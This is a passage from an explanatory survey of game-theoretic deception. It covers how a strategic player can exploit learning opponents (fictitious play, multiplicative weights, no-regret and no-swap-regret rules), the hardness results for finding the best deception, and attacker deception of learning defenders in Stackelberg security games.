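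$$V(c_1, \dots, c_k) = \max_{i:\, c_i \ge 1} \Big[ V(\dots, c_i - 1, \dots) + \text{payoff of } a_i \text{ against the target's response to } (\dots, c_i - 1, \dots) \Big]$$

For the sit-out game, the first entries are

| | 0 tails | 1 tails | 2 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 heads** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **1 heads** | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **2 heads** | −2 | 2 | 3 |

The Hider can reach one head and one tail in two ways. Playing tails and then heads earns 1 each time, for a total of 2. Playing heads and then tails loses 1 and then earns 1, for a total of 0. The table keeps only the 2, which is safe because the Guesser will behave the same way from here on in either case. The entry for two heads and two tails is 3, which matches the Hider's total after four rounds above. To find the best result for a game of $T$ rounds, the Hider looks for the largest entry whose counts add up to $T$ and traces back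 the choices that led to it.

If the deceiver has $k_A$ actions and the target has $k_B$, the running time over $T$ rounds is on the order of $k_A^2 k_B T^{k_A}$. The deceiver's number of actions is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the number of rounds, because it appears in the exponent. With ten actions and 25 rounds, there are already about 184 million tallies.

### Targets that forget

Some targets count only the last $m$ rounds. The deceiver then has to track the order of actions, because it needs to know which action is about to drop out of the target's memory. Ahmadi and colleagues' exact method stores an entry for every possible sequence of $m$ actions and runs in time on the order of $k_A^{m+2} k_B T$, so it is practical only if the memory is short.

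If the game is long as well, the deceiver can look for a cycle to repeat. In the sit-out game, a Guesser that remembers only one round guesses whatever the Hider showed last, so the Hider can win every round by alternating. A Guesser that remembers two rounds sits out whenever they differ, so the Hider does best by repeating tails, tails, heads, heads, which wins every other round. In general, one can draw a map with a point for each possible memory and an arrow for each action, marked with its payoff, then find the cycle with the highest average payoff using an algorithm Richard Karp published in 1978. However long the game lasts, the total payoff from repeating this cycle falls short of the best sequence's total by at most $3k_A^m + m$ times the maximum payoff for one round. With two actions ($k_A = 2$) and a memory of ten rounds ($m = 10$), that multiple is 3,082, so the guarantee is useful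 only in games much longer than 3,082 rounds.

For longer memories, Ahmadi and colleagues give a strategy that earns at least half of the best possible payoff, assuming that the deceiver's payoffs are never negative. They divide the game into blocks of $m$ rounds. The best sequence of actions must earn at least half its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks. The deceiver therefore ignores its payoff in every other block and uses that block to fill the target's memory with the history that makes the next block most profitable. By the end of each preparation block, the target has forgotten everything before that block, so the deceiver can keep repeating the same $2m$ actions. The deceiver computes one plan that starts earning in the first block and another that starts in the second, then uses the one with the higher payoff.

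The fast method needs only two sets of counts to find the $2m$ actions, one for the preparation actions still in memory and one for the actions played since. With three actions and a memory of 50 rounds, this takes about 3.5 million table entries, while the exact method would need about $7 \times 10^{23}$ for each round. Whether a fast method can guarantee more than half is an open question. Longer blocks waste a smaller share of the game on preparation, but the method that Ahmadi and colleagues give for them tries every sequence within a block. Against a memory of three rounds, it needs blocks of 30 rounds to waste only a tenth of the game, and even with two actions, such a block has over a billion possible sequences.

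A guarantee of half the best payoff may not include any gain from deception. Making the Hider's payoffs in the sit-out game non-negative requires adding 1 to each. Even a Hider who won every round would then average 2, so the guarantee is at most 1, which an announced coin toss already earns on the new scale. The method may still do better than its guarantee.

### Targets with an unknown rule

Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a deceiver that doesn't know exactly which rule the target follows, only that it belongs to a list of count-based rules, each with memory $m$. If the rules are deterministic, the deceiver can narrow the list by elimination. It plays $m$ actions to which at least two of the remaining rules would respond differently, watches what the target does and crosses out every rule that would have done something else. This doesn't work for rules that randomise, since a single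 response is weak evidence of which rule the target follows.

They therefore treat the problem as a *multi-armed bandit*, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to find a good one without wasting too much money on the others. For each rule on the list, the deceiver computes the $2m$ actions that would be best against it. Playing those actions counts as one pull of that rule's machine, and the payoff from the last $m$ rounds is the payout. After the first $m$ rounds, the target's memory contains nothing from earlier pulls, so the pulls don't interfere and the deceiver can use a standard bandit algorithm to choose among the rules.

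With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $F$ rules on the list, the deceiver gets at least half of the best possible total, minus a loss of the order of $\sqrt{FmT} + m$. For five rules and a memory of ten rounds, the square root is about 700 in a game of 10,000 rounds and 7,000 in a game of a million, or 7% and 0.7% of the number of rounds. The guarantee requires a "blank" action that gives both players zero and, when the deceiver repeats it $m$ times, returns the target to its opening behaviour. Many games have no such action. The deceiver only needs to find a sequence of actions with a high payoff, which it can do without identifying the target's rule.

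### Games in which the best deception is hard to find

All the exact methods become slow when both the number of actions and the memory are large. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Against a target who plays the action with the best record, it is *NP-hard* to find a sequence that comes within any constant factor of the best payoff, even in zero-sum games. A fast method for every game would therefore also give a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

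The proof encodes a puzzle called 3-SAT as a game. The puzzle has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false or $z$ is true". A solution sets the variables so that every clause holds. In the game, the deceiver has two actions for each variable, one for true and one for false, plus an action called Done. The target has one action for each variable, one for each clause and its own Done. The game lasts $n + 1$ rounds. If both players choose Done in the same round, the deceiver gets a payoff larger than everything else it could earn.

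The payoffs are such that the target chooses Done only after the deceiver has spelled out a solution. With three variables, the scores after three rounds are

| What the deceiver has played | Target's Done | Target's best other action | Target plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| a solution | −3 | −4 | Done |
| settings that give one variable twice | −3 | at least −2 | another action |
| settings that leave a clause unsatisfied | −3 | at least 0 | another action |

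So if a solution exists, the deceiver can win the jackpot only by finding one. Any method that always came within a constant factor of the best payoff would have to win the jackpot and therefore solve 3-SAT. Ahmadi and colleagues also show, by putting many copies of the game side by side, that getting within $T^\alpha$ points of the best payoff is NP-hard for any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, had proved a weaker result for general-sum games. In their game, the deceiver's actions are one-way roads and the target's are towns. When the deceiver plays a road from one town to another, the second town gets the best record and the target moves there. The deceiver earns a point each round that its road starts from the target's current town. If it leaves the same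 town twice, the target switches to an action against which the deceiver earns nothing. A perfect score therefore requires a round trip that visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard. But the deceiver may fall short of a perfect score by only one point, so this proof leaves open whether an almost perfect score is easy to get.

These theorems apply to methods that must work for every game. In the 3-SAT game, the deceiver has $2n + 1$ actions and only $n + 1$ rounds, so the number of actions grows with the length of the game. If the deceiver has only a few actions, dynamic programming still finds the best sequence quickly. The size of the jackpot also matters. If all payoffs are divided by it, so that none exceeds 1, the jackpots in all the copies add up to only about $T^\alpha$ points, a vanishing share of a long game. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open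 whether the problem is still hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that grow more slowly than $T$.

The theorems also don't show that the target is safe, because a deceiver who can't find the best sequence may still easily find a profitable one. The Hider does so just by alternating.

### Targets that change their minds slowly

The rule that always picks the best record is easy to exploit because a single coin can change the target's action completely. Many learning algorithms react more gently. The standard example is *multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge, which plays each action with a probability proportional to

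$$e^{\eta \times \text{score}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ determines how strongly the target favours actions with good records. If $\eta$ is zero, the target ignores the records, and as $\eta$ grows, its behaviour approaches the best-record rule.

Assos and colleagues calculate what alternating earns against this rule in ordinary matching pennies. When the tally is level, the target plays heads and tails with equal probability and the deceiver breaks even. When it isn't, the target leans slightly towards the wrong coin, and the deceiver earns $\tanh(\eta)$ on average. Its total over an even number of rounds is

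$$\frac{T}{2}\tanh(\eta)$$

That is about 0.38 points a round if $\eta$ is 1, 0.05 if $\eta$ is 0.1, and 0.005 if $\eta$ is 0.01. As $\eta$ grows, it approaches half a point a round, which is what the Hider wins against a fictitious player who breaks ties by tossing a coin.

The deceiver profits here because the target reacts a round late. Assos and colleagues also study a version in which both players adjust continuously. In zero-sum games, the deceiver's total payoff then depends only on how much it has played each action overall, so it can do no better than a fixed mixed strategy, which a computer can find quickly. It may still earn more than the value of the game while the target gradually abandons its bad actions, but in matching pennies it earns zero.

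Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend the favourable result for deceivers in zero-sum games to a wide class of targets, the no-regret learners. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned in hindsight with the best single action, and a *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights is such a rule if $\eta$ is suitably small. The best-record rule is not, since in the sit-out game the Guesser loses 6 points in ten rounds and could have lost nothing by always sitting out. Against a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game, the deceiver can best-respond in every round. This earns at least the value of the game per round, and no sequence of actions can earn more in total than that value times the number of rounds, plus the target's regret. Best-responding therefore falls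 short of the best deception by at most the regret, which also limits the total bonus that any deception can earn above the value of the game.

In general-sum games, the deceiver's problem is no easier when the target adjusts its play more gradually. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a near-optimal sequence of actions against multiplicative weights. The shortfall per round stays constant as the game gets longer. This holds even if the target learns very slowly and the number of actions is a small power of the number of rounds $T$, such as $T^{0.01}$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to other learning rules that rarely play actions with much worse past results than the best one. They also show that the problem stays hard when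 the deceiver can choose a mixed strategy in each round, although mixing makes it easy to compute the best strategy to announce in advance.

In all these proofs the deceiver knows the payoffs and the target's learning rule, so the obstacle is the amount of calculation. The proofs also use artificial games whose payoffs must be exact, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise the payoffs could contain before the result fails. Some special cases are easy. Assos and colleagues cite fast methods for games with two actions per player and for auctions and contracts. For example, a seller who faces a buyer with a suitable learning rule can extract almost the whole value of the trade.

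### Random games

Ahmadi and colleagues measured the typical bonus from deception in random games against a target who follows the best-record rule. They drew the deceiver's payoffs uniformly between −1 and 1. The target's payoffs were the negatives of these in the zero-sum games and independent draws from the same distribution in the general-sum games. One experiment varied the number of actions in 25-round games, and the other varied the number of rounds in three-action games. They averaged each result over 500 games.

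The average bonus was much larger in the zero-sum games than in the general-sum games, where it was consistently low. It rose with the number of actions in the zero-sum games but stayed roughly flat in the general-sum games. In both, the bonus was roughly proportional to the number of rounds.

Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that with more actions, the deceiver is more likely to have a very profitable response to the target's next move, which the deceiver can predict exactly. In general-sum games, more actions also make it more likely that some outcome is good for both players, and the deceiver can reach such an outcome openly. The benchmark may also contribute, because an announcement can be worth a lot in a general-sum game and takes effect immediately, while a learner needs several of only 25 rounds to adapt.

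They conclude that deception tends to help the deceiver in competitive settings and adds little where the players can cooperate. This is reasonable for games with independent random payoffs and a target whose every move is predictable, but it may not apply to other learners. Against a no-regret learner, the bonus per round from deception shrinks towards zero in any zero-sum game. In some general-sum games the bonus persists, even against multiplicative weights, although certain stricter learning rules make it shrink there too.

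## Which learning rules protect a player from being exploited?

The stricter rules keep *swap regret* low. Swap regret compares a player's total with what it would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with a better one. Ordinary regret compares the total only with what the best single action would have earned throughout the game.

The Guesser who used fictitious play in matching pennies lost every round. After ten rounds it had guessed heads five times, always against tails, and tails five times, always against heads, so it was 10 points down. If it had guessed heads every time, it would have broken even, so its regret is 10. If it had reversed every guess, it would have won all ten rounds and finished 10 points up, so its swap regret is 20.

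Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the deceiver's and the target's actions in round $t$, and $u$ the target's payoff. Then

$$\text{swap regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u(a_t, b_t) \,\big]$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. Ordinary regret allows only a $\pi$ that replaces everything with the same action, so swap regret is never smaller. A *no-swap-regret* learner is one whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

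If the target has only two actions, the distinction between ordinary regret and swap regret hardly matters. The only replacement that ordinary regret leaves out is exchanging the two actions. The gain from this exchange is the sum of the gains from always playing the first action and always playing the second, so swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret. With three actions, swap regret can be far larger than ordinary regret.

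### A target with almost no regret

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies deception against *mean-based* rules, which rarely play an action with a poor record. In a game of $T$ rounds, there is a small number $\gamma$ such that any action more than $\gamma T$ points behind the best one is played with probability at most $\gamma$. If $T = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, an action that trails by more than 100 points has at most a 1% chance of being played. Common versions of multiplicative weights are mean-based, and so is the best-record rule, which never plays a trailing action.

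Their example is the following game, with 0.1 filled in for a small payoff. The deceiver chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver wants the payoff of 2 in the bottom right corner, but it can't get it by announcing a strategy. If it announces Top with a probability $p$ below 1/2, the target plays Mid and the deceiver loses 2. If $p$ is between 1/2 and about 0.91, the target plays Right and the deceiver gets $2 - 4p$, which is at most zero. If $p$ is higher, the target plays Left and the deceiver gets zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

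Now suppose the deceiver plays Top for 100 rounds and Bottom for 100 rounds against a target who plays the action with the best record so far, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie.

| Rounds | Deceiver plays | Target plays | Scores of Left, Mid, Right afterwards | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Top | Left | 10, −100, 0 | 0 |
| 101–111 | Bottom | Left | −1, −89, 0 | 0 |
| 112–200 | Bottom | Right | −90, 0, 0 | 178 |

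Mid is the best choice from round 101 on, but its record from the first half is so poor that it catches up only at the very end. In the meantime, the target plays Right, and the deceiver averages 0.89 points a round.

The same plan works against every mean-based rule, so the deceiver doesn't need to know which one it faces. A rule that adjusts more gradually may be slower to switch actions while two records are close, but they are close for only a small share of the rounds in a long game. Deng and colleagues let the payoff of 0.1 shrink as the game gets longer, and the deceiver's average then approaches 1 point a round.

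The target does well by the ordinary measure of regret. It finishes with −1, and the best single action would have earned 0, so its regret over 200 rounds is 1. Its swap regret is 90, because playing Mid instead of Right would have gained 89 and playing Right instead of Left would have gained 1. The target would have earned 0 by playing Right against an announced coin toss between Top and Bottom, so it ends up only 1 worse off. Exploitation here means that the deceiver earns more than it could have earned openly, and the target may lose a lot or very little as a result.

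### Why low swap regret stops the deceiver

Deng and colleagues prove that a deceiver can average little more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. We can group the rounds by the target's action. Within each group, the frequencies of the deceiver's actions form a mixed strategy. If the target's action is a best response to that strategy, the deceiver can't have averaged more than the Stackelberg value in that group, because it could have announced the same strategy and received the same response. If the action is not a best response, the target would have gained by replacing it throughout the group, and this gain counts towards its swap regret. In a long game, a no-swap-regret learner can make such mistakes only rarely, or only when they reduce its payoff very little.

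In the example, the group for Right consists of 89 rounds of Bottom, and Mid is the best response to Bottom. Ordinary regret does not reflect Mid's advantage in these rounds because it is calculated over the whole game, where Mid's gains against Bottom cancel its losses against Top.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, turns the argument into a bound:

$$\text{deceiver's average payoff} \;\le\; \text{Stackelberg value} + C \times \text{target's swap regret per round}$$

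The constant $C$ depends only on the payoffs. In the game above, $C$ is 2, so with a swap regret of 90 the deceiver could have earned at most 180 points in total, and it earned 178.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule. Roughly speaking, a target using such a rule keeps a separate record for each of its actions, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. Hartline explains that this target starts a new record when it switches to Right. After one round against Bottom, the new record shows −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so Mid immediately looks attractive. When the target plays Mid, the deceiver loses 2.

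### No weaker condition is enough

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learning rule can end up with swap regret $R$, there is a game in which a deceiver playing against it earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value.

Suppose the target would have gained $R$ by applying some replacement $\pi$ to its play against a certain sequence of actions. Give the deceiver half of what the target would gain by making the replacement:

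$$u_{\text{deceiver}}(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\, u(a, \pi(b)) - u(a, b) \,\big]$$

A deceiver who plays the sequence then earns $R/2$. A deceiver who makes an announcement instead earns nothing, because a target that best-responds cannot gain by replacing its action. The Right column in Deng and colleagues' game has this form, with Mid as the replacement and payoffs four times as large.

A no-regret rule limits every deceiver to the Stackelberg value in every game of this kind only if the rule also has no swap regret. But Mansour and colleagues tailor the exploitable game to the rule's weakness, and the deceiver in it may need $2^N$ actions if the target has $N$. A target with high swap regret is therefore not necessarily exploitable in the game it is actually playing. In zero-sum games, for instance, low ordinary regret is enough to protect it.

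*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes each rule by its *menu*, the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an opponent can produce against it. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, except for certain degenerate payoffs, even if they work quite differently. Every no-regret rule's menu contains this one, so no other no-regret rule gives the opponent fewer options.

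Private information makes a player harder to protect. Suppose a buyer's valuation of the goods changes from round to round and is hidden from the seller. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each valuation doesn't always protect the buyer. They define a stronger condition that does, but their general method for meeting it treats every plan that assigns an action to each valuation as a separate option, so ten actions and ten valuations produce ten billion options.

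### What protection costs

A target that can't be exploited may also miss opportunities. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who pays a worker for each success, which is worth 1 to the employer.

| Worker's effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| half | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| full | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed payment is either 1/3, which gets half effort, or 2/3, which gets full effort. Both leave the employer with 1/3 a round. Against a mean-based worker, the employer can average 5/12 a round by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the game and nothing for the second. When the payments stop, the worker drops to half effort and stays there until the end, because half effort still has a higher average payoff over the game so far than no effort.

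This worker ends up with about zero, which is no better than under the fixed payment of 1/3 and worse than under 2/3. But Guruganesh and colleagues find that in other contracts of this kind, both sides earn more than under the best fixed contract, sometimes many times more. A no-swap-regret worker would miss out on that gain, because the employer would have no reason to depart from the fixed contract.

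They also find that the employer has to know fairly accurately when the game will end. If it knows only that the game will end between round $T$ and round $\gamma T$, the advantage it can guarantee over a fixed contract shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ grows. Deng and colleagues' game has a similar weakness. After round 200, Left is 90 points behind and gains only 0.1 each time the deceiver plays Top. To repeat the trick, the deceiver would have to play Top for another 900 rounds against a target playing something other than Left, and would lose 2 in each round. The deceiver's uncertainty about the length of the game may therefore be enough to give a target some protection.

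A player that uses a no-swap-regret rule may also give up the advantage of committing to a strategy first. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that when two players both use such rules, at least one of them could earn substantially more by playing its Stackelberg strategy instead, in almost every game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. To work out that strategy, the player would need to know the other's payoffs, which a learning rule doesn't require.

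Still, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that no rule dominates a no-swap-regret rule when the target knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's. One rule dominates another if it earns the target at least as much whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and clearly more for some of them. In some games, another rule does dominate multiplicative weights. But being undominated is a weak recommendation, because infinitely many other rules are undominated too, including one that always plays its part in the target's favourite outcome, whatever the opponent does.

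A target that knows something about its opponent can do better without giving up all protection. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) assumes that the target has a list of possible opponents with a probability for each, and gives a fast method for finding the no-regret rule with the highest expected payoff. The target in effect offers each kind of opponent a particular pattern of play, and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent departs from it. These patterns may let the opponent earn more than its Stackelberg value, but the target includes them because they also raise its own expected payoff.

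### A protected target can still do badly

A learning rule that limits the deceiver to its Stackelberg value can still leave the target with less than its Nash payoff. In Vundurthy and colleagues' two-by-three game, the target gets 10 at the Nash equilibrium. If the row player plays its Stackelberg strategy, choosing U one time in six, a no-swap-regret target learns to play B and earns about 7.83. The target isn't deceived and responds correctly throughout, but it earns less because the row player commits to a strategy and the target only reacts to it.

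Deng and colleagues show that no-regret learners generally can't avoid this. Unless the target has redundant actions, the deceiver can always get close to the Stackelberg value by playing its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly to break ties. An opponent may also want an outcome that is worse for the target than the Stackelberg outcome. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' analysis of menus, a no-regret rule can guarantee the target only what it would get in the long run if the opponent's sole aim were to hurt it, which is 7.3 in the two-by-three game.

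The protection also strengthens slowly. Blum and Mansour's method keeps swap regret to the order of $\sqrt{T N \log N}$ over $T$ rounds for a target with $N$ actions. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 26 after 200 rounds of Deng and colleagues' game. Hartline's bound would then still allow the deceiver about 0.26 points a round, and reducing this to 0.026 would take 20,000 rounds.

In some games it takes far longer. Hartline gives this example, here with 0.01 as the small payoff:

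| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero, since the target prefers Right whenever the deceiver might play Up. But the preference is so slight that a target who plays Left half the time against Up has a swap regret of only 0.005 a round, while the deceiver earns 0.5. The constant $C$ is 100, so to keep the deceiver's earnings to 0.1 a round, the target needs a swap regret of 0.001 a round. The same formula guarantees this only after about 1.4 million rounds.

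The number of actions matters much more for swap regret than for ordinary regret. With a million actions, the standard guarantees bring ordinary regret down to 0.1 a round in about 1,400 rounds and swap regret in about 1.4 billion, again ignoring constants. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) presents a method for which the number of rounds depends far less on the number of actions but grows exponentially as the permitted swap regret shrinks. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable when there are very many actions. Similarly, Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* that no rule can guarantee low swap regret in all games that unfold over several moves, like poker, within a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game and the accuracy required.

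Finally, a learning rule that protects one target from exploitation may not protect several targets facing the same player. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give the example of an online marketplace whose owner faces many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. They show that the owner may profit from changing its behaviour over time even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule. They also construct a set of rules that removes this incentive. The sellers don't need to know what the owner wants, but they have to know one another's payoffs, follow the rules together and compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no fast method can remove the incentive in all games unless finding Nash equilibria is much easier than computer scientists generally believe.

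## How can an attacker mislead a defender who learns from attack data?

Game theorists use *security games* to model problems such as policing an airport or patrolling a park. A defender spreads a limited number of guards over a set of sites, which most papers call "targets", and an attacker strikes one of them. Both players' payoffs depend on which site the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) lists three systems that use such games: ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport; PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard uses to protect ferries; and PAWS, which conservation groups use against poachers.

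An attacker can watch the patrols and work out how often each site has a guard, but not where the guards will be on a given day. The defender is therefore the leader in a Stackelberg game and in effect announces its *coverage*, the probability of a guard at each site.

To choose the best coverage, the defender has to know how much each site is worth to the attacker. These values make up the attacker's type, and the defender usually has to estimate them from past attacks. Rangers, for instance, record where they find snares and use the records to predict where poachers will go next. Learning from past attacks works well if the attacker always strikes the site with the highest expected payoff. But an attacker that knows the defender is learning may strike other sites to mislead the defender about which ones it values.

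### One guard and two sites

Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites. Site A is worth 10 to the attacker and site B is worth 4, and a strike on a guarded site yields nothing. If the guard is at A with probability $c$, striking A yields $10(1-c)$ on average and striking B yields $4c$. The defender wants the attacker to strike a well-guarded site, but if it guards one site too heavily, the attacker switches to the other. The defender does best by making the two sites equally attractive at $c = 5/7$, where a strike on either yields about 2.86 on average.

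Suppose the defender has come to believe that A is worth 4 and B is worth 10. It then puts the guard at A only two sevenths of the time, and the attacker can gain an average of $10 \times 5/7$, or about 7.14, by striking A.

In both cases, the defender expects the attacker to be indifferent between the sites and to break the tie in the defender's favour, as in any strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, justify this assumption by noting that the defender can very slightly reduce coverage at the site it prefers the attacker to choose, making that site strictly more attractive.

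The assumption matters to a deceiver because it determines which strikes fit the pretence. Suppose the defender loses $L_A$ or $L_B$ when the attacker hits an unguarded site. A strike on A looks normal only if the defender's expected loss there is no higher than at B:

$$L_A(1-c) \le L_B\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge \frac{L_A}{L_A + L_B}$$

An attacker who never drops the pretence can therefore earn at most $10L_B/(L_A+L_B)$ from site A.

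| Defender's losses at A and B | Lowest possible coverage of A | Attacker's payoff from the best lie | Attacker's honest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | 2/7 | 7.14 | 2.86 |
| 7 and 7 | 1/2 | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| 10 and 4 | 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

So the attacker can earn 7.14 in every round only if the defender cares more about B. If the defender would lose the same amount at either site, an attacker who claimed to value the sites at 4 and 10 would have to keep striking B. It does better to claim that the sites are worth the same, which leads the defender to guard A half the time.

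The coverage in each row is the defender's *maximin strategy*, which gives the defender the best result if the attacker always strikes where it hurts the defender most. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that leading the defender to this strategy is always an optimal lie in security games. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove the same and show how to construct the lie. The attacker pretends that its gains equal the defender's losses, except that it may have to adjust the values at the one site it wants to strike. In one of their examples, the defender responds to an honest attacker by dividing its time equally between three sites, and the attacker earns 1/3. The best lie makes the defender leave the third site unguarded. The attacker then earns 1 there, and the defender's payoff falls from 1/3 to 0.

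An attacker who lies successfully makes the defender's learning worthless, because the defender ends up with its maximin strategy, which it could have computed without any attack data. In a zero-sum game, as in the last row of the table, the attacker gains nothing by lying because honest play already leads to the same strategy. Ahmadi and colleagues found the reverse in random games, where deception helped the deceiver most when the game was zero-sum. Their deceiver gains by breaking a pattern just when the target relies on it, whereas this attacker keeps to one pattern and the defender responds correctly to it.

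### The cost of the first rounds

Gan, Guo and colleagues leave the learning phase out of their calculations because they expect it to be short compared with the time that follows. The example with losses of 4 and 10 shows what the defender can lose during this phase. Suppose the defender knows that the sites are worth either 10 and 4 or 4 and 10 to the attacker. It starts by covering each site half the time and takes the first strike as proof of the attacker's type.

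| | Round 1 | Each later round | Total after 2 rounds | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker | 5 (strikes A) | 2.86 | 7.86 | 30.7 |
| Pretender | 2 (strikes B) | 7.14 | 9.14 | 66.3 |

The pretence lowers the attacker's payoff by 3 in the first round and raises it by about 4.3 in each later round. The attacker gains overall even in a two-round game, but only because the defender treats the attacks it observes as genuine.

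### A defender who expects deception

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, study a defender who knows that the attacker may be lying. The attacker has one of several types, drawn at random with known probabilities, and only the attacker knows which. The two play a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the defender places its guards and the attacker picks a site at the same time, so the attacker doesn't know the current coverage. Both see what happened in earlier rounds, and each tries to maximise its total payoff. An attacker is *myopic* if it picks the best site for the current round, ignoring what the defender will learn from the attack. Nguyen and colleagues count any other choice as deceptive.

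The defender updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If $p_\lambda$ is the initial probability of type $\lambda$, and $y_\lambda(i_s \mid h_{s-1})$ is the probability that this type strikes site $i_s$ in round $s$ after the history $h_{s-1}$, then

$$P(\lambda \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p_\lambda \prod_{s=1}^{t} y_\lambda(i_s \mid h_{s-1})$$

Suppose an attacker is equally likely to value A more (the A type) or B more (the B type). The A type strikes B 40% of the time as a ruse, and the B type strikes B 90% of the time. After a strike on B, the defender should give the A type a probability of $0.4/(0.4+0.9)$, or about 31%. A defender who thought that attackers were myopic would rule out the A type.

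The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as in a signalling game. Each strike acts as a message about the attacker's type, and an attacker that sends a misleading message gives up the payoff it could have had at a better site. An equilibrium always exists because both players have finitely many actions.

Finding it is harder, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly. Nguyen and colleagues first prove that there is an equilibrium in which both players ignore where the guards were in the past and look only at the sequence of strikes. With five sites and one guard, this reduces the number of histories after two rounds from 625 to 25. They then work backwards from the last round. Let $v_\lambda(h)$ be the most that type $\lambda$ can still earn after history $h$, and let $u_\lambda(i \mid h)$ be its expected payoff from striking site $i$ in the current round. In equilibrium,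 every site has to satisfy

$$y_\lambda(i \mid h)\,\big[\,v_\lambda(h) - u_\lambda(i \mid h) - v_\lambda(h, i)\,\big] = 0$$

The attacker strikes a site with positive probability only if no other site would yield a higher total payoff. Similar conditions apply to the defender. A computer searches for strategies that make the largest of these products as small as possible. When all the products reach zero, the strategies form an equilibrium. The search is manageable for two rounds and up to ten sites, but with three rounds it takes more than 24 minutes for only five sites.

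Nguyen and colleagues measured how often an attacker deceives in equilibrium, using games with two attacker types, four to twelve sites and two or three rounds. They averaged over 220 games for each setting, with random payoffs between 1 and 10 for successes and between −10 and −1 for failures. The attacker deceived most when the defender was initially unsure of its type, because a single strike does little to change a firm belief. It also deceived more when there were more sites, which give it more ways to mislead and more to gain.

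With three rounds, attackers lied somewhat more in the first round than in two-round games, since they had longer to profit. They also lied when their true type had a higher initial probability, where one lie might not convince the defender but two might. Attackers who had been honest in the first round rarely began to lie in the second if the defender already had a good idea of their type. Attackers lied less when there were more guards, and they can't gain from lying if every site has one.

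The last experiment compared three pairs of players in three-round games with five sites: a myopic attacker against a defender who expects one, a deceptive attacker against the same defender, and a deceptive attacker against a defender who allows for deception. The unsuspecting defender lost heavily to the deceptive attacker. When the defender allowed for deception, its loss and the attacker's gain were both much smaller. This is good evidence that the defender's naivety, more than its use of attack data, makes it vulnerable. But in this model, a defender who allows for deception also knows the possible attacker types and each type's probability and payoffs, and can solve for the equilibrium.

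Nguyen and colleagues also consider a version in which the defender announces its coverage before every round. They prove that with two sites, two types and one guard, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never deceives. Their proof assumes that the defender doesn't choose its announcements at random and that every success brings a gain and every failure a loss. The game is very similar to the two-site example above, where lying more than doubled the attacker's payoff. They leave larger games of this kind for future research.

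### False payoffs in other games

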